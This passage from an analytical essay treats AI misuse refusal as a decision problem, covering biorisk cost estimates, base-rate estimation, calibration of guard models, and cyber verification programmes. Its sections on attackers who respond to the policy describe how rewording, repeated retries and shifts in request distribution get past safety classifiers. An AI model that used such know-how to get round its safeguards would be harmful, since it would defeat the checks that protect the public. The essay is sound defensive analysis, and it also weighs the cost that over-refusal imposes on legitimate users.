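Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion. The 90% range for expected deaths is 146 to 35,000 without AI help, and 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

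For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

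The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, also asked experts about safeguards. It reports that their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Refusals can account for only part of the reduction, because DNA screening works outside the model.

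A later trial found that AI helped novices less than forecasters expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecast for the group with language models had been 27%.

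Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, but the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. Those who answered again afterwards lowered their median to 0.2%. Their median was 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it gives little reassurance about current ones.

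The table below converts these estimates into break-even probabilities for requests for help making a pathogen. We assume that refusals prevent all of the additional risk by stopping 1,000 harmful answers a year, that a false refusal costs $5, and that each death costs $8.3 million, the value implied by Righetti's $100 billion. For the two surveys, we also assume an outbreak with 100,000 deaths.

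| Estimate | Expected deaths prevented a year | Cost of one harmful answer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues, preventing all of a 0.005% risk | 5 | $42,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Parry and colleagues, 0.7% reduced to 0.3% | 400 | $3.3 million | 1 in 670,000 |
| Williams and colleagues, 1.25% reduced to 0.4% | 850 | $7.1 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Righetti, central estimate | 12,000 | $100 million | 1 in 20 million |
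| Righetti, difference between the upper limits | 270,000 | $2.25 billion | 1 in 450 million |

The break-even probability varies by a factor of about 54,000 across the table and by a factor of 30 across the middle three rows. Anthropic's advice that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could misuse them fits a cost of about $5 million per harmful answer, which is within the range of the two surveys. Crediting refusals with only half of the risk reduction would double each break-even probability, a small change compared with the differences between forecasters.

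The decision to refuse depends on how the total risk that refusals would remove compares with the total loss to legitimate users. The figure of 1,000 harmful answers is a guess, but it doesn't affect this comparison. If the same total risk came from 10,000 answers, each would do a tenth as much harm, but a request would be ten times as likely to be malicious, so the two changes would cancel out.

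### Very large, very unlikely harms

People disagree about how much such estimates should influence policy. Some argue that the worst harms should dominate, because even a small chance of an epidemic outweighs a great deal of inconvenience. Others reply that this reasoning has no natural limit, because if the possible loss is large enough, any chance of causing it would justify refusing everything.

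The estimates above support the first argument well. In the running example, answering every malicious request would cause about $9.1 billion of ordinary harm a year (365,000 harmful answers at $25,000 each). The reduction in epidemic risk in Williams and colleagues' survey is worth about $7.1 billion a year, and Righetti's central estimate is $100 billion. A developer who ignored epidemics because they are improbable could therefore leave out most of the expected harm.

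This does not mean the model should refuse everything. Suppose 1% of the service's requests concern biology. At only $5 per request, refusing all of them would cost legitimate users about $180 million a year, while refusing all 3.65 billion requests would cost about $18 billion. To be worthwhile, the wider refusal would have to prevent another $18 billion of harm, which is more than the entire benefit in the survey. On Righetti's central estimate, at least 18% of the epidemic risk would have to come from requests unrelated to biology, which is hard to believe.

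At Righetti's upper limits, less than 1% of the risk would have to come from those other requests. The second side is right that a large enough loss can make an implausible policy look worthwhile, and capping the loss at human extinction doesn't help much. At $8.3 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would make the break-even probability about 1 in 13 quadrillion. The service would take more than 3 million years to receive 13 quadrillion requests, so no developer could measure such a probability from its traffic.

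With probabilities that small, nobody can tell whether refusing makes the catastrophe more or less likely, because the person refused might have been working on a vaccine or defending a power grid. If the loss is infinite, answering and refusing both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation favours neither. The estimates are useful only where someone can describe how an answer would contribute to the disaster and how a refusal would prevent it. They support a much lower break-even probability for help with making dangerous pathogens, but not for questions about tax returns.

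### Whose costs count

The calculations so far count everyone's losses. A company that counts only its own can refuse too little or too much. Suppose it loses $0.24 in subscriptions for each false refusal. If it bears none of the harm from misuse, its cheapest policy is to answer everything. If each harmful answer costs it $25,000 in lawsuits and lost trust, its break-even probability is about 1 in 100,000, roughly 20 times lower than the 1 in 5,001 calculated with users' losses included.

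A legitimate user who considers only their own time would prefer the model never to refuse them. Bianco weighs the time that security teams lose against safeguards designed to protect the general public, but the public also loses when those teams respond slowly to an attack on a widely used service. A developer should include that loss in the cost of a false refusal, even though it falls on people who never sent the request.

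Catastrophes widen the gap between private and public costs. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost about $830 billion at the value per life used above. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected losses would understate the harm to everyone else.

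## Choosing a threshold when the rate of misuse is unknown or moving

A developer who has settled both costs still needs a base rate to set a threshold. The running example uses a base rate of 1 malicious request in 10,000, but a real developer has to estimate the rate, and it can change from month to month.

The likelihood ratio needed to justify a refusal rises in proportion to the odds against misuse. If a harmful answer is 5,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the required ratio is about 2 when the base rate of misuse is 1 in 10,000, 20 at 1 in 100,000 and 200 at 1 in 1,000,000. The detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 95, so refusing flagged requests is better than answering everything as long as misuse is more common than about 1 in 475,000.

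If misuse were very common, refusing everything would be best. An unflagged request has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 (5% of malicious requests go unflagged, against 99% of benign ones), so refusing it is justified once more than about 1 request in 254 is malicious. A developer who can only act on the flag or ignore it therefore doesn't need a precise base rate, because acting on the flag is the better choice at every rate between 1 in 475,000 and 1 in 254.

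The base rate matters more when a developer can move the threshold. The table below assumes, as before, that scores follow bell curves. Each row gives the best threshold for one base rate, and the last three columns show that threshold's daily cost if the true base rate is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

| Threshold set for | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Cost at 1 in 10,000 | Cost at 1 in 100,000 | Cost at 1 in 1,000,000 |
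|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% | 329,000 | 171,000 | 156,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.31% | 89% | 576,000 | 85,000 | 36,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.045% | 74% | 1,291,000 | 133,000 | 17,000 |

A developer who plans for a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000,000 incurs 139,000 units of avoidable loss a day. The opposite mistake adds 962,000 units a day. Underestimating misuse is worse here because each missed attack causes such a large loss, and more attacks are missed when the base rate is high.

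### Estimating something so rare

Reviewers can estimate the base rate of misuse by reading a random sample of requests, but the sample must be very large if misuse is rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no malicious requests, and estimating the rate to within about 20% takes nearly a million requests. Showing with 95% confidence that misuse is rarer than 1 in 475,000 takes about 1.4 million requests, none of them malicious. Reviewers also make mistakes. At a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000, if they wrongly labelled 1 benign request in 1,000 as malicious, they would report about ten false cases for every real one.

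*Stratified sampling* concentrates the reviewers' time where malicious requests are most common. The developer sorts requests into bands by score, samples each band separately, and multiplies the share of malicious requests in each sample by the size of the band. In the running example, a sample of 10,000 flagged requests would contain about 94 malicious ones, which is enough to estimate the day's total of 950 to within about 20%.

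Misuse among low-scoring requests is still hard to measure. The 9.9 million unflagged requests include 50 malicious ones, and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Finding none would be consistent with as many as 3,000 malicious requests among the unflagged, three times the number among the flagged. Reviewers can sample more heavily just below the threshold. On the bell-curve assumption, the 400,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests would contain 40 of the 50 malicious ones. But an attack that the detector scores as harmless will be in the largest score band, where reviewers are least likely to find it.

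The developer can also work backwards from the number of flags, without new reviews. Since flags come from both kinds of request,

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

and therefore

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The 100,940 daily flags in the running example are 1.0094% of requests. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.0094%. Dividing that by 94%, the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate, gives a misuse rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

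When nearly all flags are false, this calculation is very sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the developer had measured that rate as 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate would double to about 1 in 4,800, and a measurement of 1.01% would make it negative. Estimating the base rate to within 20% of its true value would require measuring the false-positive rate on more than 100 million benign requests.

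A higher threshold makes the count of attacks more reliable. At a false-positive rate of 0.045% and a detection rate of 74%, about 14% of flags would be correct. A 1% relative error in the false-positive rate would then change the count by only 6%. A developer may therefore want one threshold for refusing requests and a higher one for counting attacks.

The same calculation works for any number of classes, and epidemiologists used an early form of it in the 1960s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) applied it to modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* and proved limits on its error. The method needs a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each class, estimated from labelled examples, and the classifier's average output on new, unlabelled data. The classifier can be biased or poorly calibrated, as long as its outputs distinguish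 the classes. With two classes, the detection rate only has to differ from the false-positive rate. The error bound grows as the classifier gets worse at telling the classes apart and shrinks with more data.

The method can also test whether the misuse rate has changed. If the detector and the content of each class are the same as before, the distribution of the detector's outputs can change only if the mix of classes has changed. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector that finds the disease in 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. The jump suggests an outbreak, which the developer can detect without independently diagnosing any of the new patients.

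Developers have published little that would let an outsider make such an estimate for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and don't intervene in most of them. It doesn't give the flag rate, the false-positive rate or the share of flagged requests that were malicious. A published flag rate would at least put a ceiling on the base rate, which cannot be higher than the flag rate divided by the detection rate. In the running example that ceiling is about 1 in 94, roughly a hundred times the true rate.

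### Correcting scores for a new base rate

A change in the base rate also changes what a score means. Developers often train detectors on sets with a much higher share of malicious examples than real traffic. If half of the training examples were malicious, a well-calibrated detector's score of 99% means that a request is 99% likely to be malicious when it comes from a similar set, where half of the requests are malicious.

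Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction. If *s* is the detector's probability, *b* the base rate in training and *b′* the new base rate, then the corrected probability is

*s′* = *s*(*b′*/*b*) / [*s*(*b′*/*b*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b′*)/(1 − *b*)]

Adjusting a score for a new base rate multiplies the odds of malice by the ratio of the new starting odds to the old ones. If half the training set is malicious and the real base rate is 1 in 10,000, a score of 99% becomes 0.98%, which is well above the break-even probability of 0.02%, so the model should refuse. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the same score becomes about 0.01%, and the model should answer.

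The developer can also leave the scores uncorrected and move the threshold. For this detector, the break-even score is 67% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 95% at 1 in 100,000 and 99.5% at 1 in 1,000,000. A developer who used 0.02% as the threshold on the uncorrected scores would refuse far too many requests.

The formula requires the new base rate, which Saerens and colleagues estimate from the scores. They start with the base rate in the training set and use it to correct every new score. The average of the corrected scores becomes the next estimate, and they repeat both steps until the estimate stops changing. This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models when some information is missing, in this case which requests are malicious.

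In one experiment, a neural network was trained on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested on sets of 1,000 cases with different proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, expectation-maximization (EM) estimated 14.7% and the method based on counting labels estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true share. EM's error of nearly five percentage points had little effect on accuracy in that test, but an error that large would make the method useless for finding a base rate of 0.01%. Unlike the method of Lipton and colleagues, EM also needs scores close to true probabilities.

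Both methods assume that only the proportions of malicious and benign requests change, not what each kind looks like. This is reasonable for a disease, whose symptoms stay much the same during an outbreak, but it is a poor assumption about attackers, who reword their requests to avoid detection.

Suppose attackers find a wording that halves the detection rate, while the base rate stays at 1 in 10,000. The flag count falls slightly, and the formula gives a base rate of about 1 in 20,000. The developer would conclude that misuse had halved and might raise the threshold, even though ten times as many attacks were getting through. A harmless change can cause the opposite error. If a popular course on computer security raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, the formula would give a base rate of about 1 in 860.

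*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by dividing each class into subclasses and letting their proportions change too. A detector could then adjust for a shift from phishing to malware, for example, but not for a kind of attack absent from its training data. When the content of requests changes, the detector therefore needs fresh labelled examples as well as a new base rate.

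### Choosing without an estimate

Some decision rules need no estimate of the base rate. The most cautious is *minimax*, which chooses the policy with the lowest cost in the worst case. Since the worst case could be either all malicious requests or all benign ones, the best policy makes the cost per request equal in both:

5,000 × miss rate = false-positive rate

If the developer can use only the flag, meeting this condition requires refusing 99.6% of benign requests. A developer who can move the threshold still has to refuse 42% of them under the bell-curve assumption. That threshold would be ideal if 19% of all requests were malicious. Full minimax therefore refuses many benign requests to protect against a misuse rate that nobody thinks they face.

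A more sensible version of minimax considers only plausible base rates. Suppose a developer is confident that the true rate lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. For any threshold worth considering, the daily cost is highest when misuse is most common, so minimax means planning for 1 in 10,000.

*Minimax regret* compares each policy with the one the developer would have chosen if they had known the base rate. The difference in cost is the regret, and the rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here, the largest regret always occurs at one end of the range of base rates. Raising the threshold reduces regret if misuse is rare but increases it if misuse is common, so the best threshold has equal regret at both ends. Under the bell-curve assumption, that threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.73% and a detection rate of 93.7%, with a regret of about 59,000 units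 a day at either end.

| Rule | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Cost at 1 in 10,000 | Cost at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, any base rate | 42% | 99.99% | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| Minimax within the range | 1.5% | 96.5% | 329,000 | 156,000 |
| Minimax regret within the range | 0.73% | 93.7% | 388,000 | 76,000 |

Compared with minimax over the same range, minimax regret leads to 59,000 units a day more loss if misuse is common and 80,000 less if it is rare.

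Both rules depend on the ends of the range, which are often the least certain part of the estimate. A developer who has some idea which base rates are more likely can use that instead. Only the average base rate matters, because the expected cost of any given threshold rises linearly with the base rate. If the developer thinks 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 27,000. This is 3.7 times the middle rate, because the highest rate makes up 90% of the sum. The best threshold for that average has a false-positive rate of 0.80%, nearly the same as the minimax-regret threshold.

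A fixed false-positive budget also avoids estimating the base rate, but it only hides the judgement, as the earlier table of implied costs showed. If a developer has a rough range for the misuse rate, minimax regret or a simple average seems better because both make the developer's assumptions explicit.

### A base rate that moves

Figures from autumn 2026 suggest that misuse can increase quickly. Japanese companies must report breaches of personal data to a government commission. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily average rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October.

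British officials described a similar change. At the start of November, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted a steep rise in incidents. Experts had seen many more vulnerabilities but no corresponding rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

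Neither country's reports measure what share of any AI service's requests are malicious. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, and one attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from several companies. The NCSC attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. Attacks that use an open model on the attacker's own computer never appear in a commercial developer's traffic. Attacks worldwide can therefore increase while the base rate on a particular service stays the same or falls.

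Still, a fivefold rise in the misuse rate on one service is plausible enough to plan for. If the base rate in the running example rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, the total cost under the existing threshold would be about 1.35 million units a day. The best threshold for the new rate would refuse 4% of benign requests and 98.7% of malicious ones, at a cost of about 730,000 units a day. A developer who checked the base rate only once a year could incur the extra cost for months.

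A new model can also change the rate of misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model is more useful to an attacker than its predecessor, so the predecessor's misuse rate may underestimate the new model's.

### Attackers who respond to the policy

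The base rate of misuse can depend on the refusal threshold, although the calculations so far treat it as independent. Attackers can go elsewhere when a model refuses them and come back when it stops. So a developer who measures little misuse under a strict policy cannot conclude that a lenient one would be safe.

Game theorists study this kind of conflict as an *inspection game*, in which one side decides whether to check and the other whether to break the rules. Suppose a harmful answer is worth $1,000 to an attacker, and a refusal costs them $250 because they have to replace a banned account. Trying is worthwhile only if

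(1 − detection rate) × $1,000 > detection rate × $250

which means that attackers stay away once the detection rate exceeds 80%. The developer, for its part, gains from using the detector only if misuse is more common than 1 in 475,000.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always uses the detector, its 95% detection rate drives attackers away. The developer could then avoid 100,000 false refusals a day by switching it off, but the attackers would return. At the game's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the developer uses the detector on a random 84% of requests. This gives an overall detection rate of 80%, and misuse settles at 1 in 475,000.

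If a harmful answer did the developer ten times as much damage, the overall detection rate in equilibrium would still be 80%, because that rate depends only on the attackers' gains and losses. Misuse would fall to 1 in 4.75 million, the rate at which the developer would then be indifferent between using the detector and not using it.

A developer that can commit to a policy does better than this, because it can keep the detection rate just above 80% even after the attackers have gone. Raising the threshold achieves this rate with fewer false refusals than ignoring flags at random. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detection rate of 80% requires refusing only 0.09% of benign requests, or about 8,800 a day. If removing the detector would bring back 1,000 malicious requests a day, keeping it prevents 5 million units of harm. The developer might still think the detector a waste, because its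 own traffic would show 8,800 false refusals and no attacks.

This argument assumes that attackers know the detection rate and all have the same gains and losses. Real attackers vary, so they would give up gradually as the policy became stricter. The argument also assumes that attackers lose something when they are refused. If they can retry without losing anything, no detection rate below 100% will deter them.

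Retries also weaken the detector directly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past it, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Suppose each of the running example's 1,000 malicious requests came from a different person, and each person kept trying until they succeeded or had made 20 attempts. They would send about 12,800 requests and get about 640 harmful answers instead of 50. The measured base rate would rise to about 1 in 780, even though the number of attackers had not changed. A developer should also count the people who eventually succeed, because the error rate per request makes the protection look much better than it is.

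Attempts are not fully independent. Sending the same words again will usually produce the same score, so 64% is too high for an attacker who only repeats a request. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 64%. Repeated attempts also leave evidence. If flags were independent, two from one account would raise the probability that the user is malicious from 0.94% to about 47%, and three to 99%. But an honest malware analyst would also collect flags, because the same kind of work sets off the detector every time, and treating those flags as independent would get the analyst banned.

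Anthropic makes some retries more expensive by charging for certain requests that its classifiers stop before any output. It charges for those that concern biology, the development of frontier language models, or attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, but not for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic says that it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for. The distinction is reasonable, since charging also penalises benign users whom the classifiers stop. The charge is unlikely to deter one determined person, but it could matter to someone running thousands of automated attempts.

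### Different thresholds for different users

A single base rate for all users is an average over groups that may differ greatly. Suppose that signals such as an account's age and payment history pick out 5% of the traffic in the running example, and that half of the malicious requests come from it. The base rate is then 1 in 1,000 in this group and 1 in 19,000 among everyone else. On the bell-curve assumption, the best separate thresholds give these results:

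| | False-positive rate | False refusals a day | Harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 1.5% | 154,000 | 35 |
| Higher-risk 5% | 5.7% | 28,000 | 4 |
| Other 95% | 1.0% | 96,000 | 25 |

Using two thresholds reduces both kinds of error with the same detector, and daily costs fall from 329,000 units to 269,000. But benign users in the higher-risk group are now refused nearly six times as often as other benign users, and some may be in that group only because they opened an account last week.

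Anthropic says it uses "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives, but does not list them. Keeping the signals secret makes them harder to fake, but it also prevents users from finding out why the model treats their requests differently. The signals can also be misleading when the person typing is not the account holder, as with the illegal resellers the NCSC described.

Verification lets users supply better evidence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer verified cybersecurity workers access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak, and says it is meant to reduce unnecessary friction for authorised defensive work. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, most companies should start with the first of its two tiers, Daybreak Blue, which is for defending their own systems, and need separate approval for the more advanced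 Daybreak Red. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the most capable specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, went at first to only a small number of approved customers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
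| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Anthropic still prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and warns that verified users may still meet mistaken refusals.

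Verification can change both the base rate and the cost of a false refusal. Suppose a service receives 100,000 cybersecurity requests a day, 100 of them malicious. Verified users send 80,000 of these requests, of which 5 are malicious, a base rate of 1 in 16,000. If answering a malicious request costs 5,000 times as much as refusing a legitimate one, a likelihood ratio of only 3.2 is enough to justify refusal, so a flag with a ratio of 95 still justifies it. But by the earlier estimate for incident response, a false refusal costs $401 on average, or about 80 units. If that cost applies to verified users, the required ratio rises to about 257, and the same flag no longer justifies refusal.

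OpenAI appears to consider both the chance of misuse and the harm from refusal. When it decides what access to approve, it looks at an applicant's identity and risk, but also at their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That ability affects how much the public would lose if the model refused the applicant, and has little to do with whether the applicant is honest.

In the same example, verification can hurt unverified users. The remaining 20,000 requests include 95 malicious ones, so the base rate among unverified users rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 211. That is above the 1 in 254 at which refusing everything becomes better than refusing only flagged requests. As more honest users get verified, the case for refusing the rest gets stronger, even though the remaining users haven't changed their behaviour.

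Some users will remain unverified because they are unable to join a verification programme. Anthropic's programme excludes users on its free plan. A small security-testing firm without recognised accreditation has to show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed reasons for rejecting an organisation that are unrelated to its own intentions, such as the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. According to the same edition, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

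Reviewing applications also delays access. A two-day review is quick enough for a planned project but too slow for somebody whose network is under attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have little time to prepare before attackers use AI at scale, which makes a backlog of applications more harmful. Organisations that might need access in an emergency should apply before the emergency happens.

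Honest users bear most of the loss of privacy. Anthropic may ask individuals for a government identity document and a live selfie, and it requires most participants in its verification programme to let it keep their data to monitor misuse. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that this data can include unfixed vulnerabilities in a company's own products. He describes a developer who asked Claude to look for simple security flaws in his own project. After Claude found one, the safeguards stopped the work and directed the developer to the verification programme, but he finished with an open-weight model instead. This is one person's account and doesn't identify the Claude model, but an attacker could have switched models too.

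Cornelißen recommends telling the model that the project is your own and the purpose is defence. But in the student competition, the 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused more often when users said they had authorisation, though current models may differ.

Developers still need a detector after they verify users. A verified account with weaker safeguards is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic therefore requires participants to use multi-factor authentication and replace access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI uses monitoring and legal attestations as well as identity checks, and quotes the company as acknowledging that reduced safeguards carry extra risks.

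Restrictions on everyone else also block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that limiting Astra's cybersecurity abilities would prevent some legitimate defensive work. A developer can reduce that loss by making verification quick and cheap for people who do such work only occasionally. If it cannot, its count of false refusals should include legitimate users who never apply for verification.

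## Keeping a threshold valid when requests change

A detector's error rates describe the requests the developer measured them on. If people later send different requests, a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate may give a different rate, even if the detector hasn't changed. Statisticians call this difference between the requests used for tuning and the requests users later send a *distribution shift*.

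Suppose the false-positive rate in the running example rises from 1% to 5% while the detection rate stays at 95%. The flag's likelihood ratio then falls from 95 to 19. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, a ratio of 2 is enough to justify refusal, so the model should still refuse flagged requests, even though it now refuses about 500,000 benign requests a day instead of 100,000. If 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, the required ratio is 20, and 19 is slightly too low. Refusing flagged requests would then cost about 525,000 units a day, compared with 500,000 for answering everything.

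Whether a new threshold can fix the problem depends on which scores have moved. The table shows three cases, assuming, as before, that scores follow bell curves.

| What has changed | At the old threshold | After moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise equally | 5% false positives, 99% detection | 1% false positives, 95% detection |
| Only benign requests score higher | 5% false positives, 95% detection | 1% false positives, 83% detection |
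| Malicious requests score the same as benign ones | 1% false positives, 1% detection | Detection equals false positives at every threshold |

When all scores rise equally, requests keep the same ranking, so a higher threshold restores the old error rates exactly. When benign requests change in a way that raises false refusals, a higher threshold brings the rate back to 1%, but more attacks get through. When attackers find requests that score like ordinary ones, the developer needs a better detector because the current one no longer ranks those attacks above ordinary requests.

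### Measuring and repairing calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the requests it rates 10% likely to be malicious, one in ten should be malicious. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*. The developer sorts labelled requests into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that is malicious, and averages the gaps:

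calibration error = sum over bins of (share of requests in the bin) × |average stated probability − observed share|

Suppose a detector gives 900 requests an average probability of 5% of being malicious, and 5% of them are. It gives another 100 an average of 95%, but only 75% are malicious. The gaps in these two bins are 0 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of requests in each bin, is 2 points. Many studies instead bin requests by the detector's confidence in its verdict, safe or unsafe, and compare that confidence with how often the verdict is correct.

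Guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 data sets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. On prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard's verdicts were mostly right. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 92.8%. But its probabilities were badly wrong, with a calibration error of 34.9 points.

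Newer guard models have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on seven data sets. The table gives calibration errors, in percentage points, for the largest version of each model.

| Guard model | Average error | Best data set | Worst data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 2.1 | 23.8 |
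| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8 | 2.5 | 29.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 26.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1 | 4.2 | 35.5 |

LLaDA-Guard is the team's own model. Error varies more between data sets than between models, so a model's average error is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular service. Three of the eight models did worst on a data set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Users who write such prompts would get many more false refusals than the averages suggest.

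*Temperature scaling* is the simplest fix. It converts each probability to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), divides by a number called the temperature, and converts the result back. The developer picks the temperature that best fits labelled examples kept out of training. A temperature of 2 turns 99% into 91% and 1% into 9%, and leaves 50% unchanged. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also raise or lower every score. The base-rate correction of Saerens and colleagues is a special case of Platt scaling that only adds a number.

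Neither method changes the order of the requests, so a developer who sets the threshold by counting false positives would refuse the same requests with or without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling matters to a developer who compares scores with a break-even probability, but the result is sensitive to small changes in the temperature. A corrected probability of 0.02% corresponds to a raw score of about 1 in 25 million at a temperature of 2, and about 1 in 4.5 million at 1.8. The developer can't tell which temperature is right from a set of examples that mostly score between 5% and 95%.

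Recalibrating a score can fail when requests change. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to a score that predicts harmful intent from a model's attention patterns. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 4.5 points to 0.9 on the original data and lowered it on five of the changed data sets. On prompts that the team had translated out of English and back, it raised the error from 4.1 points to 17.1. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling removed only part of a language model's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

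Some errors need new training because no correction that preserves the order of the scores can remove them. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a guard model that rated two refusals with much the same meaning 98% and 41% likely to be safe. They trained the model to give paraphrases the same score. This cut calibration error by up to 40%, about as much as temperature scaling does, although they had not trained for calibration.

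### What an average error hides

A detector that gave every request in the running example a 0.01% probability of malice would have zero calibration error, because 0.01% of the requests are malicious, but it would be useless for identifying which ones. To avoid rewarding such a detector, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

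The choice of bins can hide errors too. With ten equal bins, the break-even probability of 0.02% and the 0.94% probability of malice for a flagged request both fall in the first bin, which covers 0% to 10%. Scores could be far too high on one side of the threshold and far too low on the other, and the errors would cancel out in the bin's average.

Rare attacks barely affect the average calibration error. Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that if a detector gives near-zero scores to *m* attacks among *N* requests, those misses add at most *m*/*N* to the calibration error. In the running example, the 50 attacks missed each day would add at most 0.0005 percentage points, and missing all 1,000 would add at most 0.01 percentage points.

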